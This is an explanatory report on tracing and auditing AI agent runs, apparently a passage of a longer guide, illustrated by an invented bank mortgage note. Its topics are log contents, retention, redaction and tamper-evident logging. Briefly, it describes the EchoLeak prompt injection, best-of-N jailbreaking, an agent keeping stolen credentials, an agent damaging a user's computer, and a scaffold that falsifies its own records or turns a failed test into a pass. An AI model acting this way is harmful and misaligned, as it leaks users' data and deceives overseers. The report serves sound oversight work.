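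Components that condensed one page at a time did much better, and only 3.8% of AI-Q's single-page extracts had problems. This suggested giving the orchestrator the extracts directly instead of the researcher's notes. On 50 tasks, that change raised AI-Q's citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and its citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. From the same baseline, telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The standard errors for recall are between 3.2 and 4.1 points, so the gains in recall could partly be chance.

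The method is useful for deciding which component to fix, but too unreliable to settle a dispute about one sentence. On 50 sentences that people also labelled, its verdict matched theirs 76% of the time. It also needs a full record of what each agent received and produced, and Hirsch and colleagues had to write separate code to extract that record from each system.

### Versions, approvals and owners

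Even a perfect trace of a run leaves out the decisions that people made beforehand. Ojewale and colleagues propose recording those decisions in the same chronological log as the technical events, which they call an audit trail.

In one of their scenarios, a clinic uses an assistant to draft visit notes. Its leaders approve a limited rollout on the understanding that clinicians will review and edit every draft. Months later, the patient safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results, often after visits where the clinician had used the assistant. To investigate, the office needs to know which version of the assistant and which prompt template were in use at each visit, and who approved the assistant's wider use. In many organisations, this information is scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and emails.

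An audit trail records the versions of prompts, search indexes, tool definitions and safety rules as well as the version of the model. A record of model versions alone would miss many changes, because an organisation can change an assistant's behaviour without touching the model. The audit trail also records three kinds of human decision as events. An approval allows something to go ahead, a waiver permits an exception to a normal control, and an attestation is a formal statement, for example that an evaluation is complete. Each event record includes the person responsible, the reason, any conditions, and the model, dataset or deployment it applies to.

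For the mortgage note, an audit trail might contain these invented entries:

| Date | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Index version 12 built | Contains edition 6 of the lending policy, with a 40% limit |
| 10 August | Approval | The head of lending operations approves index 12 for mortgage notes |
| 25 September | Waiver | The head of lending operations postpones the next rebuild to 31 October, on condition that loan officers check the limit by hand |
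| 1 October | Policy change | Edition 7 takes effect, with a 45% limit |
| 20 October | Agent run | The agent writes the note using index 12 |

The auditor can now see that the out-of-date index resulted from a deliberate decision that came with a safeguard. The auditor next needs to find out whether anyone told the loan officers about it. Software could also use the same records to enforce some rules, for instance by refusing to deploy a model without prior approval.

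But the order of events does not prove what caused what, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. The waiver came before the wrong note, but the model might have written "40%" from memory even with an up-to-date index. To find out, the bank would have to re-run the agent with edition 7.

Ojewale and colleagues also built a small Python library to show that existing software can produce such a trail with few changes. It includes a command-line tool that lets compliance staff record approvals, waivers and attestations without editing the application's code. No one has tested whether people would fill in the reasons honestly or whether auditors would find them useful.

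### Gaps in current systems and benchmarks

None of the systems in the 71 works that Wang and colleagues reviewed explains how evidence, tools, memory and messages between agents together produce an output.

Few systems record detailed provenance and use it for several purposes. Tools that check citations mostly ignore tool calls and memory, while tools that block unsafe actions often don't check whether the evidence supports what the agent writes. A bank would need to combine several products to trace statement 5 from the policy library to the loan officer.

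The second gap is that none of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey's catalogue tests the complete chain, from evidence and tool results through memory and intermediate statements to the final answer and its effects. Citation benchmarks provide correct answers only for the links between claims and the sources that support them. Security benchmarks may label whether untrusted text influenced a tool call, and debugging benchmarks may label the step that caused a failure. None measures how well an agent repairs the damage after someone traces an error. Hirsch and colleagues cover more of the chain than most, from web page to finished report, but not memory or actions in other systems.

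Such a benchmark would be hard to build, because there may be no single correct graph. Two careful annotators can disagree about whether an unnecessary passage counts as a dependency, or whether a new observation or an earlier plan triggered a step. Wang and colleagues suggest accepting any graph from an agreed set, or scoring each link separately and giving less weight to the ones that annotators dispute. There is also no agreed measure yet of how complete a trace is, because the missing parts are unrecorded. Testing completeness would require a reference system that records everything.

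Their search started from 15 works and followed citations, so it may have missed relevant systems, and nobody outside the team checked their ratings. The ratings are generous in that each group of benchmarks gets the score of its best member, but no group gets the top score for labelling provenance links or for testing recovery.

The third gap is that published descriptions of these systems rarely mention any protection against later changes to a trace. This matters little to developers debugging their own software, but an external auditor usually has to get the trace from the company under audit, which could have changed it.

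## What a complete log records and how long it is kept

Protecting a trace against later changes is worthwhile only if the trace contains what an auditor needs. A complete log lets an outsider reconstruct a run. No log records everything about a run, so whether the log is complete depends on the questions a later reviewer will ask.

### Completeness depends on the questions

A developer investigating why the bank's agent is slow needs little more from the log than the timing of each step, but an auditor who has to confirm that a person approved every search of an applicant's file needs a record of each approval.

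Ezell and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant with access to a user's inbox. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to disclose confidential data, without the user doing anything. Public advisories describe that sequence, but they don't show whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or distinguished them and followed the hidden instructions anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces. To judge Microsoft's repair, they would also need the change log for its defences.

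An organisation can look for such questions before anything goes wrong. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built an AI tool for hazard analysis, the study of how a system could cause harm, then used the same method on the tool itself. The failures they found included an unlogged model call and governing rules that change between runs. From these and other failures they derived eight requirements, including logging every call and recording versions. When they had the tool analyse its own design, two strong models together produced all eight requirements, as measured by a keyword count, while two weaker models produced three. A bank that uses a weaker model for this exercise may therefore miss some of the fields it needs.

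Once it has its questions, the organisation can test its log on a real run:

1. Someone outside the development team picks a finished output at random, such as a mortgage note from last month. Picking from the outputs matters, because a run with no log would never come up in a selection from the logs.
2. An outsider receives the log of that run and the stored files it refers to, and may not question the developers.
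3. The outsider writes down the exact text that the model received at each call, every action and its result, the configuration, and each person who approved or changed something.
4. The organisation compares the rebuilt inputs with hashes recorded during the run, and the rebuilt final text with the note on file. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one character of the text produces a different code.

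Anything the outsider has to guess is a gap in the log, but an unrecorded action may leave no visible gap. The organisation can check for missing records by planting events in a test run, such as a failed search, and seeing whether the outsider finds them. It can also compare the log with records that someone else keeps. If the credit bureau bills the bank for 412 reports and the log contains 409 calls, three calls went unlogged.

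### What to store

Most of the fields below come from a table by Ezell and colleagues that matches types of information to the incident causes they can reveal.

| What to store | Question it answers | What the bank could miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full input to each model call, in order | What text did the model receive? | Whether the credit report reached the model |
| System prompt | What standing instructions applied? | An instruction about borderline cases |
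| Retrieved content as the model received it, with source and version | What did the document contain that day? | That the policy passage came from an old edition |
| Reasoning trace, marked as full, summarised or withheld | What reasons did the model generate? | A wrong date of birth in the working text |
| Tool calls, with arguments, results and errors | What did the agent request, and what came back? | A second credit report that the agent ignored |
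| Filter decisions | Did the scaffold block or alter anything? | A privacy filter that cut the date of birth from a request |
| Versions of the model, scaffold, prompts, indexes and tools | Which system produced this output? | An update the day before |
| Settings, such as temperature and seed | Under what conditions could someone re-run it? | That the agent ran with unusually random settings |
| Identities of the user, the agent and any approver | On whose authority did the agent act? | A search that nobody approved |
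| Times and order of steps | What happened before what? | That a corrected credit report arrived after the note |
| State of other systems before and after an action | What did the action change? | That the agent had already marked the application as refused |
| Human edits, with old and new wording | Who wrote the final text? | A deleted sentence in the applicant's favour |

Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of tokens, and the seed is the number that starts the random choices.

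Ezell and colleagues recommend logging the inputs and outputs of every component, including the model and the scaffold's filters. Suppose the model generates a request with the applicant's name and date of birth, and the privacy filter in the table removes the date of birth before the request leaves the bank. The bureau receives only a name and returns the wrong person's file. A log of the model's output alone would make this look like the bureau's mistake.

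Their table has no row for human edits, but the log of a high-stakes task needs to include them, as the dispute over the draft order in the Georgia murder case shows.

Some information belongs outside the log of a single run. A version number is useful only as long as someone keeps the software or document it refers to. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep a change log for each new model version, covering the training data, feedback and learning methods behind the update, and any changes to the scaffold.

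### One entry for the mortgage note

This invented entry records the model call that wrote the note. The short codes stand for full hashes.

```
run                note-0417, application 5581
step               4 of 4: write note
time               20 October 2026, 14:03:07 to 14:03:19 UTC
requested by       loan officer L-212
model requested    lending-model (latest)
model that ran     lending-model-2026-09-15
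settings           temperature 0.2, seed 8841
versions           scaffold 4.2.1, prompt template 17, policy index 12
input, in order    system prompt       9c41    3,120 characters
                   task                2ad6       64 characters
                   application form    e07a    8,464 characters
                   policy passage      51bd    1,180 characters
                       (from edition 6, full length 96,300)
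                   credit report       b8f2   12,907 characters
whole input        77e0   25,735 characters
reasoning          c3f8   summary only, full text withheld by provider
output             04be    1,012 characters
filters            personal-data filter: no change
errors             none
```

The entry lists the input in pieces, and the scaffold stores the full text of each piece under its hash. An outsider can join the pieces in order and check the result against the hash of the whole input. The line for the policy passage shows that the model received about 1% of the document, from edition 6. If edition 7 was already in force, a reviewer can see that the passage was out of date.

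The call to the credit bureau has its own entry, which contains the exact request the bank sent. If the officer edits the note the next morning, the scaffold adds another entry with the old and new wording and leaves the first entry unchanged.

### What usually goes missing

A log often contains a web page's address but not its text, and the page may change. Ezell and colleagues suggest linking to archived copies of public documentation for the tools an agent used. This works less well for pages the agent read during its task, because a site may have tailored the page to a user's location or history, or shown it only after a login. The scaffold has to save its own copy of those pages.

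**Reasoning.** A provider may withhold a model's reasoning trace or return only a summary. The log should state which happened, because an empty field could also mean that the model generated no reasoning. A summary is a separate output from the trace and may omit the step an investigator needs.

Logging software may cut off a field at a fixed length, so a long credit report can lose its last page. Recording the original length as well shows reviewers that text is missing. Failed calls also need clear labels. When DeepSeek-V3 gave eight truncated responses in the hazard-analysis tool, the software recorded them as "not applicable" and carried on. This kept the failures in the record, but "not applicable" is also a valid answer in that tool, so a separate label would be safer.

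**Actions outside the scaffold.** The scaffold records only what passes through it. If an agent runs a program, the log contains the command but may not show which files the program changed or which sites it contacted. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent that had remote access to a user's computer, altered the system and left the machine unusable. They also point out that a log of browser snapshots may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

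Some of this evidence disappears quickly. OpenAI offers temporary computing environments, called containers, where a model can run code. It deletes a container's data when the container expires. Tool servers run by other companies follow their own retention policies. A bank that wants these records has to copy them during the run.

### Logging only a sample

Many systems log only a fraction of their runs to save space. If the bank logs a random 1% of runs, the chance that it has the log of one disputed note is 1%. If five runs contributed to a decision, the chance of having at least one of them is

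1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

and the chance of having all five is one in ten billion. For a 95% chance of having at least one, the bank would need to log about 45% of its runs.

Records of related runs matter most when each run looks harmless on its own. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. An investigator who had only one in every hundred sessions would probably not see the pattern.

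The bank could instead sample by applicant and keep every run for the applicants it selects. There is then only a 1% chance that it has records for a particular applicant, but if it does, it has the complete history. The bank could also wait until each run ends and keep those that ended in an error. This catches crashes but misses the mixed-up credit file, because that run finishes normally.

Sampling is good for measuring averages. At a million runs a day, a 1% sample gives 10,000 logs, which is plenty for estimating an error rate. But a sample can't support a review of each decision, so a high-stakes task needs a log of every run.

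### The cost of storage

Storage costs are a weak reason not to log text. If a large service handles a million runs a day and each log takes 200 kB, about the size of a short book in plain text, it produces 200 GB of logs a day, or 73 TB a year. At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, storing a full year of logs costs about $1,800 a month. Logs for the bank's 10,000 notes a year would take only 2 GB.

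Logging every full input can make the total much larger, because an agent's scaffold usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each of 20 steps adds 10 kB, the run contains 200 kB of distinct text, but a log that stores every full input takes 2,100 kB. At that ratio, the yearly total rises from 73 TB to about 770 TB. Storing each piece once under its hash, as in the sample entry, avoids most of this growth.

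Images take up more space. An agent that operates a browser might produce 100 screenshots of 500 kB in a run. A million such runs a day would produce about 18,000 TB a year, and at that scale an organisation has to choose what to keep.

### What providers keep

Model providers usually keep text only for a short time, and their standard logs serve the providers' own purposes, so they may not replace a bank's own log. OpenAI, for example, uses its logs to enforce its usage policies and limit harmful use. The table gives the main terms as of November 2026, from OpenAI's documentation and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Covered Models*. An API is the interface through which a company's own software calls the model.

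| Service | How long the provider keeps prompts and responses | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Up to 30 days in monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; some features store data until the customer deletes it |
| OpenAI API, zero retention | Not kept in monitoring logs | Images that may show child sexual abuse; features that are not eligible |
| Anthropic API, default | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for flagged content; longer if the law requires it |
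| Anthropic's most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2 | At least 30 days | Longer for safety investigations or if the law requires it; temporary zero retention for eligible customers |

If the bank refuses an applicant on 20 October and the applicant complains in January, the provider will normally have deleted the text. Providers keep flagged content longer, and Anthropic keeps the associated safety scores for up to seven years. But its classifiers detect breaches of its usage policy, and an ordinary mortgage note with a wrong credit file doesn't breach that policy. The provider's log would also lack the bank's approvals, index versions and edits, so the bank needs its own log.

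The records a provider keeps can vary by model and product. Google keeps prompts and responses for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on its cloud platform for up to 30 days, but its logging of prompts for other companies' models and open models is off by default. Anthropic's enterprise plans keep data indefinitely by default. If a customer sets a shorter period, Anthropic schedules everything older for permanent deletion as soon as the customer saves the change. An administrator who shortens the period as routine cleanup before an audit could therefore delete years of evidence.

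Courts can order companies to preserve records they would otherwise delete. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms allow longer retention when the law requires it, so such an order overrides the normal schedule. But the order can't recover text the provider has already deleted. A bank should also stop its own automatic deletions as soon as it learns of a dispute.

### Zero retention and customer-held logs

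Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts or responses after processing a request, with limited exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Zero retention restricts only the provider, so a bank with such an agreement can keep its own complete log. If it doesn't, investigators may have no text to examine after an incident.

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. A system that checks each request separately and then discards it can't detect that they are related.

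Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept. Some must tell their own clients about every company that stores their data, and some work under rules about who may see legal or medical material. OpenAI took a different position in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a way to look for misuse across requests without keeping the text. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal.

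Both companies now let customers store the data themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system designed with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. The customer can keep inputs and outputs in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, while Anthropic's automated software analyses a rolling window of them. The customer pays its cloud provider for the storage, and Anthropic charges nothing for the service. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report for the customer's security team. Pogorelec, who covered the public beta in November 2026, notes that these reports contain no prompts or responses.

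This arrangement could also help auditors, because an organisation that stores the text for monitoring can keep it for later reviews. But a store of prompts and responses may leave out filter decisions, software versions and human edits, which a complete log includes. Companies can also do without a provider's log by running an open model on their own computers. More of them are considering this, according to Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*.

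### Personal data and redaction

A mortgage log contains an applicant's income, debts and date of birth. Data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR limit how much personal data organisations may collect and how long they may keep it. Ezell and colleagues add that privacy rules and confidentiality agreements can prevent companies from keeping some logs or showing them to outside investigators. Uncertainty about liability also discourages companies from documenting incidents in full.

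Logs are attractive to thieves too, because they combine data that the bank otherwise keeps in separate systems and may include passwords from tool calls. The bank should restrict who can read the logs and record each access. Anthropic limits human review of its own retained data to a small group of approved people and logs every access in a record that those people can't alter.

The bank loses less evidence if it redacts a log (removes sensitive details) when sharing it rather than when writing it. If the bank's software deleted every date of birth as it wrote the log, nobody could later tell whether the request to the bureau had included one. Ezell and colleagues recommend redacted logs in incident reports and fuller logs for investigators who need them.

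As a compromise, the bank can replace each personal detail with a code and use the same code wherever that detail appears. In the log, the form and the request might then both contain "date-71", while the credit report contains "date-38". A reviewer could see that the bureau returned the wrong person's file without learning anyone's date of birth. The bank would store the list linking codes to real values separately and restrict access to it more tightly. A re-run would still need the original values, because the model might behave differently on coded text.

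### Storing hashes instead of text

Some systems avoid storing sensitive text by logging only its hash. By default, the tool built by Tetteh and colleagues writes one line for each model call, with the time, step, model, temperature, seed, token counts, response time and any error. It records only a hash and a length for the prompt and the response. A separate file for each run records the software version, the exact command, and hashes of the system description and governing rules. The tool logs the full text only if the user asks for it.

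If such a log takes 2 kB per run, a million runs a day need 0.73 TB a year instead of 73 TB. The log can also settle a dispute about a document. If the bank produces a credit report and claims the agent received it, an auditor can compute the report's hash and compare it with the one in the log.

But the auditor can do this only if someone has kept the report. A hash can't be turned back into text, so an auditor who has only hashes can't read what the model received, search it for a name or notice an odd instruction. Even one extra space gives a different hash, so the auditor can't tell a trivial change from a serious one from the hashes alone.

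Hash-only logging suits Tetteh and colleagues because they publish their tool's input files, so anyone can rerun the recorded command. But in the bank's case, the credit bureau will update the applicant's file, and the old version may then be unavailable. The bank could log only hashes of documents it reliably archives, such as editions of its lending policy, but it needs to log the full text of anything from outside.

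Hashing also protects short pieces of data poorly. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so anyone with a laptop can hash them all in less than a second and look for the hash that appears in the log. The bank can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the hash, but then an auditor needs the key, or the bank's help, to check a match.

### The case against logging everything

The best argument against logging everything is that nobody will ever review most runs, while every stored log puts someone's data at risk. That is a good reason not to keep full text forever, but it applies less to keeping it for a limited time where errors do serious harm.

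Ezell and colleagues propose keeping logs longer when the risk is higher. Developers and deployers would keep complete logs for a default initial period and extend it if an investigation is needed. They could set a longer period from the start when an agent helps with financial decisions, can make purchases from a user's account or handles material related to weapons. Anthropic also ties retention to risk, but it judges risk by the model's capability and the danger of misuse. Its 30-day minimum would not cover a mortgage note written by one of its older models, even though the applicant can lose a home because of the decision. Deployers should therefore set their own retention periods according to how the model is used.

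The next table applies this to the four tiers of tasks introduced earlier. The periods are only illustrations, and the law may set longer ones.

| Tier | What to keep after the first 30 days | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Low | Nothing | – |
| 2. Moderate | Times, versions and hashes | One year |
| 3. Serious | Inputs, output, versions and human edits | Until the time for complaints has passed |
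| 4. High | Every field in full, with copies of the sources | Until nobody can challenge the decision |

The bank keeps the full log of every task for the first 30 days because a task may turn out to belong in a higher tier, as when a manager uses a meeting summary to dismiss someone. If the bank notices within that time, it still has the full log.

This policy needs much less storage than keeping everything. For the service with a million runs a day, keeping every run for five years would take 365 TB. Under the policy, 30 days of full logs take 6 TB. If 1% of runs are in tier 4 and are kept for five years, they add less than 4 TB, though tiers 2 and 3 would add more.

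Guidance that followed a May 2026 meeting of AI developers, government institutes and academics in Singapore divides responsibility for the log. Agent developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected. Deployers should adapt the logging to their use, protect the logs and set up alerts. When several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should keep the records consistent.

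The guidance also calls for logs to capture how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions. A log alone can't show this, because establishing influence usually takes a re-run.

Finally, developers should give end users a way to inspect what an agent did on their behalf. At the bank, the end user is the loan officer, so the applicant, who has the most to lose from a wrong note, would need some other right to see the log.

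## Showing that a log has not been altered

When the refused applicant complains, the log that could settle the matter is on the bank's own computers. Suppose it shows that the agent left the date of birth out of its request to the credit bureau, so the mixed-up file was the bank's fault. Anyone at the bank who can edit the log could add the date of birth and make the mistake look like the bureau's.

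Careful reading is a poor way to detect an altered log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed one thing in each of 115 records of agent runs and asked AI models and people which records had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the untouched ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones.

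A tamper-evident log doesn't stop anyone from changing it, but it lets others detect the change.

### Hashes and hash chains

An auditor who has a log entry's original hash can tell whether the entry has changed. Most of the systems in this section use SHA-256, a hash function that turns a text into a 256-bit code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. But if the hash is stored next to the entry, whoever edits the entry can replace the hash too.

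A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of the next one:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the two texts. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value ("GENESIS" in the library by Ojewale and colleagues). To check the log, software recomputes every hash from the start and reports the first one that doesn't match.

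Suppose the log of the disputed note has eight entries, and someone adds the date of birth to entry 4. The codes are made up and stand in for full hashes.

| Entry | Event | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loan officer starts the run | 3f1a | 3f1a |
| 2 | Search of the applicant's file | 8c20 | 8c20 |
| 3 | Search of the policy library | d47e | d47e |
| 4 | Call to the credit bureau | 19b5 | e2c8 |
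| 5 | Agent writes the note | 60fd | 7a31 |
| 6 | Officer edits the note | b7a3 | 05de |
| 7 | Officer approves the refusal | 2e98 | c914 |
| 8 | Bank sends the refusal letter | f056 | 4b6f |

If the editor changes only the text of entry 4, the software computes the hash e2c8, finds 19b5 in the log and reports a mismatch. If the editor also replaces the hash of entry 4, the check fails at entry 5, because the hash of entry 5 depends on 19b5. To hide the change, the editor has to recompute every hash from entry 4 onwards, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The chain is then consistent again, and only someone who knows that it used to end in f056 can tell from the new final hash, 4b6f, that the log was changed.

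Deleting the last two entries is even easier because the first six still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for AI systems that design genomes, therefore has the verifier use an independently held count of the entries as well as the latest hash. In a short test of its log, *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) detected edited entries and forged signatures but not the deletion of entries from the end.

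### Digital signatures

A signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a linked public key, which anyone may have. Software uses the private key to compute a signature for a text. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text.

If the bank's software signs each entry, an employee without the private key can't rewrite the chain unnoticed. But whoever controls the key can rewrite the log and sign it again. Nian and colleagues rank protection on a four-level scale: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. An auditor who doesn't trust the bank should ask who holds the key before relying on a signed log, even though signing is the top level.

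### Merkle trees

To check entry 4 against the last hash of a chain, an auditor also needs every later entry. If the bank keeps one log for all its notes, those entries include other applicants' data. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check one entry without seeing the rest. The software hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, is left.

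```
                      root
               /                \
          H1234                  H5678
         /     \                /     \
      H12       H34          H56       H78
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    H1   H2   H3   H4      H5   H6   H7   H8
```

To prove that entry 4 is in the tree, the bank supplies the entry and three hashes: H3, H12 and H5678. The auditor then takes four steps:

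1. Hash entry 4 to get H4.
2. Join H3 and H4 and hash them to get H34.
3. Join H12 and H34 and hash them to get H1234.
4. Join H1234 and H5678 and hash them to get the root.

If the result matches a root that the auditor already trusts, entry 4 is unchanged. The auditor can confirm this without seeing the contents of the other seven entries.

Doubling the number of entries adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of n entries contains about log₂ n hashes. For a million entries, the proof contains about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes take up 640 bytes.

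These techniques are much older than AI agents. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) traces Merkle-tree timestamping to work by Haber and Stornetta in 1991.

### Lodging the latest hash with an outsider

The bank can recompute its own chains, trees and signatures, so someone else has to keep a copy of the result, a practice called anchoring. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source logging package for agents that needs an outside witness to store only the number of entries and the latest hash at regular intervals. The witness learns nothing about the applicant from these. If it recorded "8, f056" on 20 October, a log that ends in 4b6f exposes the edit, and a log with six entries exposes the deletion.

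The witness has to be independent of the bank. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if an append-only log is kept within the operator's own systems, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured what each layer adds. Their recorder chains the entries, builds a Merkle tree for every 100, and lodges a hash for each tree on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. They tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions and recorded how often the check noticed:

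| Change to the log | Chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | With outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep a second, conflicting version | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. The 100% for Merkle trees without an anchor assumes that the tamperer did not change the stored trees. The last row matters in disputes because a bank could give one version of its log to a regulator and another to the applicant's lawyer. Each version would pass every internal check, and only a shared outside record would show which one the bank had lodged.

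An operator can still rewrite anything added since the last anchor. With one event per second and an anchor every 100 events, that leaves a gap of 100 seconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues project that anchoring 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. With a public blockchain, two organisations in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. A bank and its auditor usually can agree, so a timestamping service or a transparency log may be simpler and cheaper for them.

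An anchor also doesn't preserve the log. If the bank loses its files, the lodged hash proves only that a log existed.

### Public transparency logs

A transparency log is a growing Merkle tree that an outside organisation runs and anyone can inspect. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. According to *Right to History* (2026), Certificate Transparency now protects billions of certificates.

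The bank could submit its latest hash each night and receive an inclusion proof, which works like the three-hash proof above. The log's operator could cheat too, so the log also offers consistency proofs, which show that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one. Suppose an auditor saved the root, H1234, when the tree had four entries. When the tree has eight entries, the operator supplies H5678, and the auditor joins it to H1234 and hashes the pair. If the result matches the new root, nobody has changed the first four entries.

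The operator might still show different trees to different people. Some logs guard against this by having independent witnesses sign each root.

### Logs that have to last for decades

The cryptography that protects a mortgage's log can become insecure before the mortgage ends. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public, and they don't affect the post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST, which are signature and encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Several of the agent logs described here use a signature method called Ed25519, which is not one of those standards. Whether or not the new weaknesses affect Ed25519, a bank should plan to replace the signatures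 on logs it keeps for decades.

Outside anchors also help here. Someone who learns to forge the bank's signatures in 2035 can sign a false entry and date it 2026, but the entry won't match the hash that the bank lodged in 2026, provided the hash function remains secure.

Privacy law may require the deletion of logged content. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' actions that allows this by chaining hashes of the content instead of the content itself. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted content but keeps the row, and it logs the erasure as a new entry. An auditor can still verify the chain and so confirm that a decision took place and what it was, but can no longer read the details.

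### Why the recorder should be separate from the agent

All these methods protect whatever the recorder wrote, even if it is wrong. The recorder is usually the scaffold, the same code that runs the agent, so a faulty scaffold can write a faulty log and then protect it. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this by giving a coding tool called aider a hash chain over its own record and making it falsify that record during the run. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, but a second record, which the researchers kept outside the scaffold, showed the falsification every time.

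Records can also be wrong by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research scaffold, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several, the scaffold rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of the 28 SWE-agent records with GPT-5.5 lacked calls that the model had made, although every record looked complete.

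The outside recorder used a program between the scaffold and the model to save every request and reply, and used the surrounding test environment to log every process started and every file changed. The scaffold could not write to the outside record or reach the model by another route. Software then compared the outside record with the scaffold's own, looking for items that appeared in only one of them.

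Dai and colleagues set the rules for this comparison before running three scaffolds with GPT-5.5. The software detected 64 of 66 alterations. In the 84 untouched records, it flagged only calls that SWE-agent had in fact dropped.

Recording at both points matters if the scaffold also gives the model false information. In one experiment, the scaffold changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result. The saved messages therefore contained the false result, but the environment had recorded that the test program ended with an error. That record exposed the change in all 11 runs where it happened.

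The tasks took at most seven minutes each, so longer and messier runs could be harder to compare. The operator also controls the outside recorder and could rewrite both records. Dai and colleagues checked for this by retrieving the model provider's copies of 708 model calls, which matched theirs exactly.

At the bank, the agent and its scaffold should send events to a recorder they can't edit, preferably one run by another team.

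### What a verified log proves

Suppose a witness recorded the entry count and latest hash on 20 October, and the bank's log still matches them a year later. The match proves that the entries up to 20 October are the same, and in the same order, as when the bank lodged the hash, but not that they were true when the recorder wrote them. If the scaffold recorded a date of birth that it never sent to the bureau, the chain would preserve that false entry too.

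Hashes, signatures and anchors don't prove that a log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a formal proof, which an example can illustrate. Suppose a bank's agent makes three searches in a month, all with approval. If it also made a fourth without approval, and the bank's software left that search out of the log, the log would be the same, with the same hashes, signatures and anchors. An auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so a verdict of "every search had approval" would be wrong in the second.

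Proving a violation is easier than proving compliance. An auditor needs only one authentic record of a search and a complete approval list that doesn't include it to show that the bank broke its rule. Showing that the bank always followed the rule requires evidence that would have revealed any unapproved search, which the bank's own log can't provide.

In an example Zhao constructed, an agent's signed and chained log lists three emails with attachments and passes every check. The company's mail gateway, which all outgoing email must go through, shows four. The auditor still can't conclude that the agent hid one, because a person may have used the same account.

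### Partial answers to omission

The simplest protection is to number the entries. *aiAuthZ* includes a sequence number in each row's hash, so a jump from 42 to 44 shows that a row is missing. But an event that never reached the recorder leaves no gap, and someone who rewrites the whole chain can renumber it. Numbers are more useful when another organisation issues them. If the credit bureau numbered the bank's requests, the bank could not hide a gap by renumbering its own log.

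Receipts go further by having the other side sign a record of what it received. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which each service that an agent calls signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. The receipt contains a hash of the request. In the mortgage case, the bureau's receipt would match a request without a date of birth, but not the bank's edited entry.

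Someone who steals a service's key could sign false receipts and backdate them. Figuera's solution is to use the time the transparency log accepted each receipt, which the thief can't choose, and reject any receipt accepted after the service cancelled the key. False receipts accepted between the theft and the cancellation would still pass.

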